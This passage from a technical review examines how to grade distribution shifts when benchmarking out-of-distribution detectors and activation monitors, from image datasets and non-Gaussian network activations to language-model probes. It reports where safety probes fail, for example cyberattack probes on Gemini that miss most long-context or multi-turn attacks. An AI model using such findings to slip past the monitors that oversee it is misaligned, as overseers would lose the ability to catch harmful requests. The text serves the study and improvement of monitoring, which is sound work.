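The generator for "Near OoD" images receives a penalty for LPIPS and a reward for MI, so its images resemble the training data but show no recognisable class. On ImageNet, they look like patches of familiar objects in a jumbled order. A second generator makes "Shifted" images by transforming real ones. It receives a reward for LPIPS and a penalty for MI, so it changes the images' appearance while preserving their class.

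Mukhoti and colleagues then kept only the images whose MI fell within a chosen range, which was 0.4 to 0.8 for ImageNet. The lower limit excludes images too similar to a familiar class, and the upper limit excludes images too dissimilar. On this set, an ensemble of vision transformers reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 on two conventional sets. They take such results as a sign that even strong detectors have room to improve. But the upper limit removes images that would have been easy for an uncertainty-based detector, so their choice of range partly determined how difficult the test was.

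They validated the sets with measures that had not guided the generators. By FID, the Near OoD version of CIFAR-10 was slightly closer to the original data than CIFAR-100 was, and much closer than images of house numbers. A separately trained ensemble mostly gave the Shifted images their original labels and the Near OoD images wrong ones. These results confirm the two categories but don't provide a continuous scale.

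They also report that detectors rank in broadly the same order on the generated set as on conventional ones. Their figures for convolutional networks warrant some caution, because they report an AUROC of 0.58 for MSP on a ResNet-50 with OpenImage-O, while Yang and colleagues report 0.84 for the same detector, architecture and image sets.

### Whether the measuring network favours similar detectors

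All these measured scales depend on a network's features, and so do most detectors. A scale may therefore favour detectors that respond to the same features. A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that detector A reads one feature and detector B another, and that original images score as standard Gaussians on both. Each shifted image has an equal chance of moving by 0 or 2 standard deviations on each feature, independently. Over all the shifted images, both detectors have an AUROC of 0.71. Now grade the images by A's feature:

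| | Low grade | High grade | All shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Detector B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Detectors A and B are equally good, but A appears to track the severity of the shift and B appears to ignore it. Grading the shift by B's feature would reverse this result.

IS-OOD shows a similar pattern. On ImageNet-21K, KNN's curve rises most steeply from level to level. KNN scores an image by its distance to near neighbours, which is also how the benchmark assigns its grades. GradNorm's curve is one of the flattest, yet its AUROC over all the images is higher than KNN's. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm relies on low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract. If so, its flat curve is partly due to the benchmark's severity scale and shouldn't count against it.

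Other results fit the objection less well. MDS also measures distances in feature space, but its AUROC rises more slowly than that of MSP, which measures no distances. On Syn-IS, ASH overtakes KNN. The eight detectors also run on a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, not on CLIP. The risk would be greater for anyone using IS-OOD to test detectors built on CLIP.

Long and colleagues defend CLIP as a fair measure of shift severity because its training data were so broad that it should represent both the original and the test images accurately. This answers the worry that the scale is noisy, but an accurate network can still weight some differences more than others.

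Yang and colleagues offer a better safeguard by measuring distance with a network that none of the detectors use. This network was trained without labels on PASS, a separate collection of images. However, it has the same architecture as the classifier under test, so the two may still share some blind spots.

The way Mukhoti and colleagues selected images should favour detectors that use ensemble entropy. The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction equals its MI plus a non-negative term, so every image they kept for ImageNet has an entropy of at least 0.4 nats under the ensemble that selected it. Detectors of this kind had the highest AUROC on the generated images for all six architectures. They also had the highest on all four conventional sets, so the selection did not create their lead, though it may have raised their scores.

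A benchmark can also grade content without any network. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) uses WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to group ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parents. It then splits each group between the original and shifted sides, for example by putting the dalmatian on the original side and the Great Pyrenees on the shifted side. Nine CLIP-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 on this split, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 on conventional sets. Adding corrupted images, renditions and newly collected photographs to both sides lowered every AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07 but hardly changed the detectors' ranking (rank correlation of 0.90).

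Using WordNet to grade shifts can't favour a detector through shared features, but similarity in meaning doesn't always match similarity in appearance. Yang and colleagues found while building their set that "scuba diver" and "aqualung" are far apart in the hierarchy, although nearly all the pictures of both show a diver wearing the apparatus. The split also gives only a single step, not a series of levels.

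Different measures rank the same shifts differently, so no choice of features removes the problem entirely. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tracked two similarity measures in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* while a generative model trained on butterfly pictures processed various images. SSIM, which compares local structure, separated flipped and partly blacked-out butterflies from normal ones. LPIPS responded strongly to CIFAR pictures but much less to the partly blacked-out butterflies.

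They also prove that, for almost any single number computed from an image, different shifts can leave that number's distribution unchanged. They apply this to detectors' scores, but it also holds for a benchmark's severity grades. A benchmark builder can therefore grade the same images on two unrelated scales and trust a ranking only if it holds on both. Training a classifier to separate the images at each severity level from the originals would add a lower bound, in nats, on the divergence between them.

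## How network activations differ from Gaussian mixtures

Grading images by a network's features ranks them but does not measure the size of a shift in nats. If a monitor reads activations, the test builder can shift the activations directly by recording activation vectors, fitting a Gaussian mixture to them, and using CCM to rotate and translate them until the sKL reaches a chosen value. That value is only as accurate as the mixture's fit to the activations. Measurements on current networks contradict, in several ways, the common assumption in detector research that activations are roughly Gaussian.

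### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the best-known detector built on this assumption. It reads f(x), the activations of the penultimate layer, which is the last one before a classifier's outputs. From the training images it computes the mean activation vector μc of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ averaged over all the classes. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

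min over c of (f(x) − μc)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μc).

This treats the activations as a Gaussian mixture with one component per class and a shared covariance. Sharing the covariance is partly necessary because a covariance matrix for 1,024 activations has 524,800 free entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by noting that if every class has a Gaussian density with the same covariance, the log ratio of any two densities is linear in the activations. The class probabilities then have the softmax form that a classifier's last layer computes. They infer that the activations of a softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians, but the softmax form doesn't imply Gaussian densities. Densities of the form exp(wc·f) g(f), suitably scaled, lead to the same softmax form for almost any non-negative function g. For example, g can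 have heavy tails, or be zero wherever an activation is negative, without affecting the classifier's outputs.

They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was as accurate as the original classifier. This supports the class means and the directions between them, but it provides little evidence about the tails, where a detector works.

The detection results are weaker support for the Gaussian mixture model than they seem. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers, setting the threshold to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The plain Mahalanobis score rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, while the earlier detector ODIN rejected 86.6%. Mahalanobis detection reached 96.4% only after Lee and colleagues altered each image slightly to improve its score and combined scores from several layers.

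### What the random-matrix theorem covers

*Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) gives a proof where Lee and colleagues had a conjecture. The proof relies on a property called concentration. A random vector is concentrated if any function of it stays close to its average, provided the function never changes by more than the distance the vector moves. The probability of a large deviation must fall exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension. Gaussian vectors have this property, and operations that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor preserve it. A GAN makes images by applying such operations to Gaussian noise, and a classifier applies more of them to the images, so its activations on those images are also concentrated.

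The theorem is about the Gram matrix of inner products between the activation vectors of n inputs. It assumes independent inputs, a bounded number of classes, and class means whose length grows no faster than the square root of the dimension. As n and the dimension grow in proportion, the matrix's eigenvalue distribution and leading eigenvectors come to depend only on the mean and second moments of each class, so they match those of a Gaussian mixture with the same moments. This match is enough to predict how spectral clustering and some linear classifiers will perform.

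The theorem does not describe the density of the activations, the probability of rare values or the ratio p0/p1, which determine a KL divergence. Seddik and colleagues show that the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, preserves concentration. A layer of ReLU outputs can therefore satisfy the theorem even though its values are never negative, which is impossible for a Gaussian.

For real photographs, the evidence comes from simulation. With three convolutional networks and 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers, the eigenvalues and the two leading eigenvectors matched those of a Gaussian mixture for both generated and real images. This result is useful for training a linear classifier, but it doesn't justify computing an sKL from the mixture.

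### Vector lengths and heavy tails

In 1,024 dimensions, nearly every vector drawn from a standard Gaussian has a length between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked whether the activation vectors of real classifiers vary as little in length. For SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 penultimate activations, they compared the actual lengths with lengths simulated from the fitted class Gaussians. The simulated lengths varied little, but the actual ones had heavy tails and varied far more, both between classes and within them. The activations also had heavier tails than a Gaussian along each direction that Müller and Hein plotted.

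Under concentration, certain functions of a vector, including its length, should stay near their averages. The condition behind the random-matrix theorem therefore looks doubtful for this network too.

Müller and Hein also tested the assumption that all classes share one covariance. They measured the mean squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions. For SwinV2-B it was 0.26, so a class's variance typically differs from the shared one by about half. Sampling error would contribute only about 0.002. But a vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe scored 0.05, and the lengths of its activation vectors varied roughly as a Gaussian model predicts. The two networks have similar accuracy on ImageNet (87.1% and 84.5%), so accuracy doesn't indicate whether the Gaussian model fits.

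Uneven vector lengths make the sKL computed from a single fitted Gaussian too low for a translation. Suppose half the vectors come from one Gaussian and half from another with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. The fitted Gaussian averages the two variances. But in high dimensions a vector's length shows which group it belongs to, and a translation is much easier to detect in the tighter group. A translation with a fitted sKL of 1 has a true sKL of about 1.56. For a rotation about the mean, the fitted sKL stays roughly correct because a rotation's sKL depends on ratios of variances, which are the same in both groups.

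On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis detector gave short activation vectors normal scores whether or not the image was in-distribution. Black and other single-colour images tend to produce short activation vectors, which explains why the detector often accepted them.

### A few very large activations

Activations in language models differ from Gaussian mixtures more sharply. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition of a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These activations appear in a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens (words or word fragments), typically the first token or a punctuation mark. In Gemma-3 they exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold.

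Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how abrupt the effect is in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They fed random sequences of five tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 activations per token. In their detailed example, one coordinate of the first token was 8.8 at the input to an early layer, while no other coordinate exceeded 2 in magnitude. The layer turned this into massive activations, which can reach about 400 in this model. The same coordinate lay between −0.8 and 1.1 on the other four tokens, and no massive activations followed.

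The large activation values hardly depend on the input text. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their magnitude stays fixed within specific coordinates whatever the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's activation vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs. When Owen and colleagues replaced the large values in LLaMA-2-7B with their averages, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed at 5.13, but it rose to 8,977 when they set the values to zero. A test that injects shifted activations into a running model could therefore break the model by changing just a few of these large values.

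Some models depend little on massive activations, and some have none. Setting them to zero in Phi-4 raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23, and Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo-2. Small models may have a milder form. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found the same pattern of outliers in Pythia-14M, but at magnitudes well below 100.

Rare, very large activations can make a fitted sKL far too small. If a coordinate is 1,000 times the median magnitude on one token in 50 and Gaussian on the rest, its variance over all tokens is about 8,900 times its variance over the ordinary tokens. If the builder fits a single Gaussian and shifts this coordinate by one fitted standard deviation, the fitted sKL is 1. For the ordinary tokens, that shift is about 94 standard deviations, and the true sKL is close to 9,000.

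CCM usually starts by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This doesn't help, because it leaves ordinary tokens with a variance of about 1/8,900 in this coordinate and about 1 in the others. A mixture with a separate component for the affected tokens describes the data better, but the component for ordinary tokens has extremely unequal variances across coordinates.

### Covariance in 4,096 dimensions

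Many language models have 4,096 activations per token. Each mixture component with a full covariance matrix then has 4,096 × 4,097/2 = 8,390,656 free covariance parameters.

With too few samples, a rotation of a round Gaussian looks like a real shift, as it did in 128 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation has a fitted sKL of about 17 nats even with a million independent samples, although its true sKL is zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 nats would take about 1.7 billion samples.

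Unequal variances cause a different problem, because the sKL of a rotation grows with the ratio of the variances. If one variance is 10,000 times the other, a rotation of about 0.57 degrees in their plane gives an sKL of 1. The rotation lowers the variance along the original high-variance axis by only about 0.01%, but it doubles the variance along the original low-variance axis.

When CCM rotates many planes together, each angle must be even smaller. Suppose half of 4,096 directions have variance 10,000 and the other half have variance 1. CCM can then reach an sKL of 1 by rotating all 2,048 randomly oriented planes by 0.018 degrees each, which moves each vector by about 0.03% of its distance from the mean. The shift has the intended size by the Gaussian formula, but it is hard to think of a real change in a model's inputs that would look like this.

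A shift like this also favours some detectors. A rotation about the mean doesn't change a vector's Euclidean distance from the mean, so a detector that uses that distance has no power. But the average squared Mahalanobis distance rises, from 2 to 3 in the single-plane example, because it gives most weight to the directions with the least variance.

The smaller variance is also harder to estimate. For large ratios, the fitted sKL is nearly proportional to the ratio, so underestimating the smaller variance by half roughly doubles the sKL. Rescaling the coordinates doesn't fix this, because two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9998 have the same variance ratio of 10,000 between their two diagonal directions.

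*Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis detector is often not of full rank, meaning that the recorded activations have zero variance in some directions. The matrix then has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives those directions zero weight. A translation along one of them therefore has a fitted sKL of zero. But if the activations really never vary in that direction, the actual sKL is infinite for even a tiny translation.

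Adding a small constant to every variance makes the covariance matrix invertible, but the choice of constant then determines the sKL. For a translation of 0.1 along a direction with no variance, the sKL is 1 with a constant of 0.01 and 10,000 with a constant of 0.000001.

### Values that the network cannot produce

Activations after a ReLU are never negative. Rotating them usually makes some negative, so the true KL is infinite, as it was for rotated whole numbers. CCM can still tune the rotation until the sKL computed from the fitted mixture is 1.

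The mismatch can be large even in a layer with two units, where each activation is the ReLU of an independent standard Gaussian. The activations have equal variances and no correlation, so any rotation about the mean has an sKL of zero under a single fitted Gaussian. But a rotation of 10 degrees makes at least one activation negative in about half of the vectors. With hundreds of units, nearly every rotated vector has a negative entry. A detector that only checks signs would then catch almost all of them with no false alarms, even if it could not detect realistic shifts.

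Many newer classifiers don't apply a ReLU to their penultimate activations. Of the ten strong ImageNet models listed in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026), only ResNet-152 and RegNet-Y-640 have penultimate activations that are never negative. Activations that can be negative may still have a lower bound. EfficientNet uses the SiLU function, whose output never falls below about −0.28, and averaging over image positions preserves that bound.

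Normalisation layers in language models impose a less obvious constraint. In LLaMA, as Mao and colleagues describe it, the layer divides the activation vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Once the weights are divided out, the squares of the d coordinates therefore add up to almost exactly d. Activations read straight after this layer lie on a curved surface, and nearly any translation moves them off it. A monitor could detect the shift by computing this one sum. Activations read before the normalisation don't have this constraint.

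### Tokens from one text

CCM and the random-matrix theorem both assume independent samples. The tokens of a text aren't independent, because they share a subject and style and because a language model computes each token's activations partly from those of earlier tokens.

This changes how much evidence a batch contains. Suppose that a shift moves every token of a 500-token text by one standard deviation along some direction. For independent tokens the sKL of the whole text would be 500. If each pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.1 along that direction, it is

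500 / (1 + 499 × 0.1) = 9.8.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real value depends on the model, layer and direction. But an sKL of 1 per token doesn't determine how easily a monitor can detect the shift in a text.

Dependence between tokens from the same text also reduces the effective amount of data for fitting. For anything that varies mainly between texts, a million tokens from 2,000 texts are closer to 2,000 independent samples than to a million. Sampling whole texts, or keeping one activation vector from each, makes the samples independent if the texts are unrelated, but it leaves far fewer vectors for estimating eight million covariance entries.

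### Detector rankings on different networks

If activations from different networks have such different distributions, a detector may do well on one network and badly on another. Guglielmo and Masana found extreme cases among detectors that edit the penultimate activations before computing an energy score from the classifier's outputs. SCALE and ASH-S multiply activations by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. With non-negative activations r is at least 1. If some are negative, the total can be close to zero or below it, and the scaling no longer works as intended. All the networks below classify ImageNet:

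| AUROC | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, unedited | 0.840 | 0.768 | 0.594 | 0.724 |
| ReAct | 0.872 | 0.843 | 0.809 | 0.791 |
| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.562 | 0.269 | 0.227 |
| SCALE | 0.904 | 0.591 | 0.652 | 0.686 |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 0.866 | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.815 |

SCALE and ASH-S rank first and second on ResNet-50, the only one of the four networks with non-negative activations, and ASH-S scores far below chance on two of the others. Guglielmo and Masana's method, Ranked Activation Shift, sorts an input's activations and replaces each one with the average value at the same rank on original data. The method doesn't require activations to have a particular sign, and its AUROC varies much less across networks.

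The theory behind SCALE models activations as Gaussians with negative values set to zero, and requires the ratio of mean to standard deviation to be higher on original images than on shifted ones. Guglielmo and Masana found the reverse in three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detectors on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and on a vision transformer. On VGG-13, scores computed from the classifier's outputs did best for near shifts, but scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the shifts grew. On the transformer, most of the best scores for larger shifts measured how badly a few principal directions reconstruct an activation vector. Changing the training loss also affected the rankings, and for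 far shifts on VGG-13, one alternative loss brought the Mahalanobis detector into the leading group.

These changes were partly predictable from neural collapse, the tendency of each class's activations to shrink towards the class mean late in training. A predictor that used only measures of collapse on VGG-13 chose shortlists of detectors for ResNet-18, a related network. The gap between the best shortlisted detector and the best available one was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size. A ranking of detectors on one network's activations is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another's, even when the shifts have equal sKL in both.

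### Repairing the model or avoiding it

Müller and Hein divide each activation vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This makes the lengths equal, which also reduces the heavy tails and the differences in variance between classes. On SwinV2-B, the variance difference fell from 0.26 to 0.12. With the threshold set to accept 95% of original images, the detector missed 26.7% of shifted images instead of 41.6%. Over 44 networks, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Two of the three networks that did not improve were augreg transformers, whose activation lengths were already regular. This is consistent with the explanation that normalising helps by making the activations fit the Gaussian model better.

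Normalising the vectors improves the detector but makes CCM harder to apply. Normalised vectors all have length 1, and translating them or rotating them about the data's mean changes almost every vector's length. The builder could instead shift the original vectors and normalise them afterwards. The sKL after normalising is then at most the sKL before it, because processing data can't increase a divergence. Massive activations also remain a problem after normalising. If one coordinate is 400 and the other 2,047 have a standard deviation of 1, the normalised vector still points almost entirely along that one coordinate.

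Working in a principal subspace, which keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most, reduces the number of parameters and removes the directions of little or no variance. With 50 directions, each covariance matrix has 1,275 free entries instead of 8.4 million, and rescaling the directions to equal variance prevents the half-degree rotations. The builder should first set aside tokens with massive activations, which would otherwise determine the leading directions. Projection also improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 of 64 comparisons in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's experiments on convolutional networks.

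A shift inside the subspace leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, so detectors that measure only the part outside the subspace can't respond to it. These detectors were among the best on the vision transformer. The sKL computed in the subspace is also only a lower bound on the sKL for the full vector, because the two parts can depend on each other, for instance by sharing an overall scale, and a detector could respond to the mismatch between them after the shift.

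Heavier-tailed mixtures address only the tails. A natural choice replaces each Gaussian with a multivariate Student's t-distribution, a Gaussian whose scale varies randomly between vectors. This adds only one parameter per component, the degrees of freedom ν. In high dimensions, fitting a Gaussian to such data makes the sKL of a small translation too low by a factor of ν/(ν − 2), or 1.67 when ν is 5, and fitting the right t-distribution would remove that error. A t-mixture would still give probability to negative ReLU activations, and it has as many covariance entries as a Gaussian mixture. Fitting is already difficult in practice. Müller and Hein note that attempts to use even ordinary Gaussian mixtures as detectors for existing ImageNet-scale classifiers have not yet succeeded.

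The builder can also shift the inputs and let the network compute the activations. Every activation vector is then one that the network can produce, with the right signs, constraints and dependence between tokens. But the builder no longer controls the size of the shift in the activations. If the sKL of the inputs is known, it is only an upper limit, and the sKL of the activations can be anywhere from zero up to that value. Jaziri and colleagues point out that a few black pixels are clearly anomalous in an image but may hardly change a network's activations. They also mention that adversarial images look almost identical to normal ones but produce very different activations. This is consistent with the upper limit, because a small change in pixels can still produce a large sKL between the inputs.

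Exponential tilting restores some control over the size of the shift. If the builder reweights real inputs by a feature of their activations, such as the projection onto one direction, the sKL of the recorded activations is known exactly, without assuming they are Gaussian. For a language model, the builder reweights whole texts, each with a single value of the feature. Like any reweighting, tilting can't add kinds of activation that are absent from the original data.

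## Graded shifts for monitors that read language-model activations

Developers monitor a language model's activations mainly with probes and anomaly scores. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations with labels such as "attack" and "harmless". Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. An anomaly score needs only activations from trusted inputs, and measures how far a new input's activations lie from them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tries several such scores, including the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean at each layer, the local outlier factor (which compares how isolated a vector is with how isolated its neighbours are), and the density under a normalizing flow (a network that gives every vector an explicit density).

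### Detecting a shift and working under it

A shift test can measure whether a monitor detects the shift or whether it still does its own job on shifted data. The AUROC compares shifted inputs with original ones in the first case, and harmful with harmless inputs within the shifted data in the second. An anomaly score should detect the shift, but a probe for cyberattacks ideally wouldn't react when users switch from English to Portuguese.

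Suppose a linear probe scores harmful inputs two standard deviations higher than harmless ones, giving an AUROC of 0.92, and its threshold gives 5% false alarms. If a shift then raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless inputs within the shifted data is still 0.92, because the order of the scores hasn't changed, but the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. Conversely, the scores can lose their connection to the labels while keeping the same overall distribution, in which case the probe stops working and the failure can't be detected from its scores alone.

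An evaluation therefore needs the error rates at the original threshold as well as both AUROCs.

### Experiments with long contexts, languages and medical exams

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Almost all of the 3,175 training examples were short, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. They also set the thresholds on short prompts. For the long-context test, they placed attack requests before, after or inside large amounts of code. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000.

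| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads (highest-scoring tokens) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |

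Averaging fails because a 100-token request contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average over 900,000 tokens. Taking the maximum avoids this, but then any single harmless token can trigger a false alarm. The error rates are measured at a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the linear probe could no longer rank attacks above harmless prompts or whether all its scores had dropped below the threshold.

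The number of long-context attacks in the test set is unclear. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718, but say that 436 were left after they removed overlaps with the training data. Nearly all the published miss rates equal a whole number divided by 231, which suggests that the set had only 231 attacks. If so, the linear probe caught two of them, and the set is still large enough to show that the probe failed.

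They name this shift but do not measure its divergence. If every long prompt is longer than every short one, the KL divergence is infinite, and a monitor that only counts tokens would detect the shift perfectly.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained probes on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o to detect harassment and violence. The probes read a layer at 75% of the model's depth. They were tested on 522 of 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. One experiment tested transfer from English to other languages, and another tested transfer between single messages and multi-turn conversations. When the model was asked about the category before its activations were read, probes transferred at least as well as a plain probe in all four comparisons. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features, which re-express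 activations as a few active components from a large dictionary, transferred worse than the plain probe in two of the four.

Tillman and Mossing plot these AUROCs but do not tabulate them, and they too name the shifts without giving their sizes. Some AUROCs were higher on the shifted data than on the original kind of data. Tillman and Mossing point out that the two test sets may not be equally difficult, so the change in AUROC does not isolate the effect of the shift.

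A paired design largely removes this problem. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had a language model rewrite 500 questions from the medical exam set MedQA in four styles, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one in each style. They trained linear probes to tell right from wrong answers on the textbook-style versions of 400 questions. The other 100 questions supplied 200 test statements in each style, so every style covered the same facts. They probed every second layer of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

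The average AUROC was 0.775 in textbook style and 0.095 lower in the other styles. In a separate comparison, moving to new medical specialties lowered it by 0.031. It fell further on two other exam collections, by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA. The researchers used the test data to choose the best layer for each style, which inflates the AUROC, but the style gap stayed between 0.08 and 0.16 under other ways of choosing a layer. The threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was much less stable than the AUROC, ranging from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles for one model.

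Mishra and colleagues measured the style shift by perplexity rather than as a divergence. Under a reference model, clinical notes and colloquial text had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. Log-likelihood therefore fell by roughly 1.8 to 1.9 nats per token, which combines the divergence with any change in entropy. Styles with higher perplexity also had larger drops in AUROC. Between collections, however, a larger shift could lower AUROC less than a smaller one. Questions from a public medical forum were further from MedQA than either exam collection on every surface measure, yet the probe had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70 on them with the two larger models, compared with 0.52 to 0.60 on MedMCQA across all four models.

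### Partial scales for the size of a shift

*Legible Failures* (2026) also changes one thing at a time when testing a probe that detects when a model links the wrong items in its prompt. One of its shifts varies the amount of interfering material. The levels of this shift can be ordered, but the paper states no divergence for them. The probe still outperformed the model's own confidence by 0.100 on average across six models and three shifts.

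*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring a shift in activations. It describes each input relative to a set of reference inputs, or anchors, from the original data. Inputs from real conversations lay further from the anchors than curated prompts, and the paper suggests that a probe transfers better when the anchors cover the new data well. For a shift from one set of mathematics problems to another, anchoring raised a probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75.

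Another scale measures how far the useful direction has turned. It compares the probe's direction with the direction of a probe trained on the shifted data, using a cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), this similarity predicted AUROC on new domains almost perfectly (R² of 0.98). Ying and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.93 across three models and 24 datasets. They also derived the relation for Gaussian scores. If the two classes are far apart, a similarity m gives

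AUROC = Φ( √2 · m / √(1 − m²) ),

so a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.79. This scale needs labels for the shifted data, and it predicts whether the probe still does its job, not how detectable the shift is.

No published test appears to fix the divergence between original and shifted activations in a language model. The closest is *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which adds a random vector to the activations and tunes its length until the model's next-token probabilities change by a target amount. It measures this change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint and can't exceed 0.69 nats. Because this controls only the effect on the output, two vectors that change the output equally can have very different effects on the activations that a monitor reads at an earlier layer.

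### Mixing in a known share of shifted prompts

The easiest way to grade the shift in such a test is to mix the two prompt sets, drawing each prompt from the shifted set with probability π and from the original set otherwise. As with images, KL(P0, mixture) is then at most −log(1 − π), and the same bound holds for the activations at every layer. This method needs no model of the activations, and each test prompt is as realistic as the set it comes from.

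The opposite divergence, KL(mixture, P0), has no such limit. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) works through the same asymmetry for a model that has learned to produce a small share of unusual outputs. If 5% of a standard Gaussian's mass moves six standard deviations away, KL(P0, mixture) is 0.05 nats and KL(mixture, P0) is 0.70. At twelve standard deviations, KL(P0, mixture) is still 0.05, but KL(mixture, P0) is 3.4. The builder can set KL(P0, mixture) by choosing the share alone, but setting the sKL would require a density model of the activations.

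The share also sets an exact limit on power. When π is 1%, a batch of 50 prompts contains no shifted prompts 60.5% of the time, and such a batch is indistinguishable from an original one. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore cannot detect the shift more than 43% of the time.

Error rates at a fixed threshold change in proportion to π. If 10% of attacks came in long contexts, the averaging probe for Gemini would miss 22% of all attacks instead of 14%. The probe's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts is not linear in π, because it also compares original harmful prompts with shifted harmless ones. If the shift in the earlier example raised every score by two standard deviations instead of one, the AUROC would be 0.92 on only original or only shifted data but 0.84 on an equal mixture.

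### Editing prompts in steps

Mixing changes only how many prompts differ. To vary how much each prompt differs, a builder can edit every prompt by degrees, for instance by rewriting a quarter, then half, then all of its sentences as clinical shorthand. At each step, the builder trains a new classifier to separate edited prompts from originals, and its held-out accuracy gives a lower bound on the sKL. An accuracy of 55% gives a bound of 0.04 nats, and 75% gives 1.1 nats.

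Both versions of a prompt should go in the same set, training or held-out, or the classifier may learn the subjects of particular prompts instead of the edit. Sampling error also matters at the scale of the medical experiment. With 200 held-out prompts, an observed accuracy of 75% supports a claim of only about 70%, which lowers the certified value from 1.1 to 0.7 nats. Even a perfect score certifies only about 8 nats, a limit that a series lengthening prompts from 10,000 to 900,000 tokens would probably reach at its first step.

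The builder knows the edits exactly, and the lower bound requires no model of the activations, but there is no upper bound. Larger edits also don't guarantee larger divergences, so the builder should order the steps by the measured values as well as by the edits.

As with image benchmarks, the classifier that sets the scale should not be a copy of the monitor. It could read the text instead of the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. A one-to-one map preserves KL, so in exact arithmetic the classifier's bound from the text also holds for the activations. However, the evidence of the shift in the activations may be in a form that no practical monitor could read.

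Edited prompts are possible inputs, but real users might never type them. Editing can also make the labels wrong. Mishra and colleagues had other language models judge the rewritten wrong answers, and removing those judged poor changed the average style gap by at most 0.0023.

### Adding a vector to the activations

A builder who wants an exact displacement can leave the prompts alone and add a vector to the activations. After recording activations at the monitor's layer and estimating their covariance Σ, the builder picks a direction u and adds

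v = Δ · u / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

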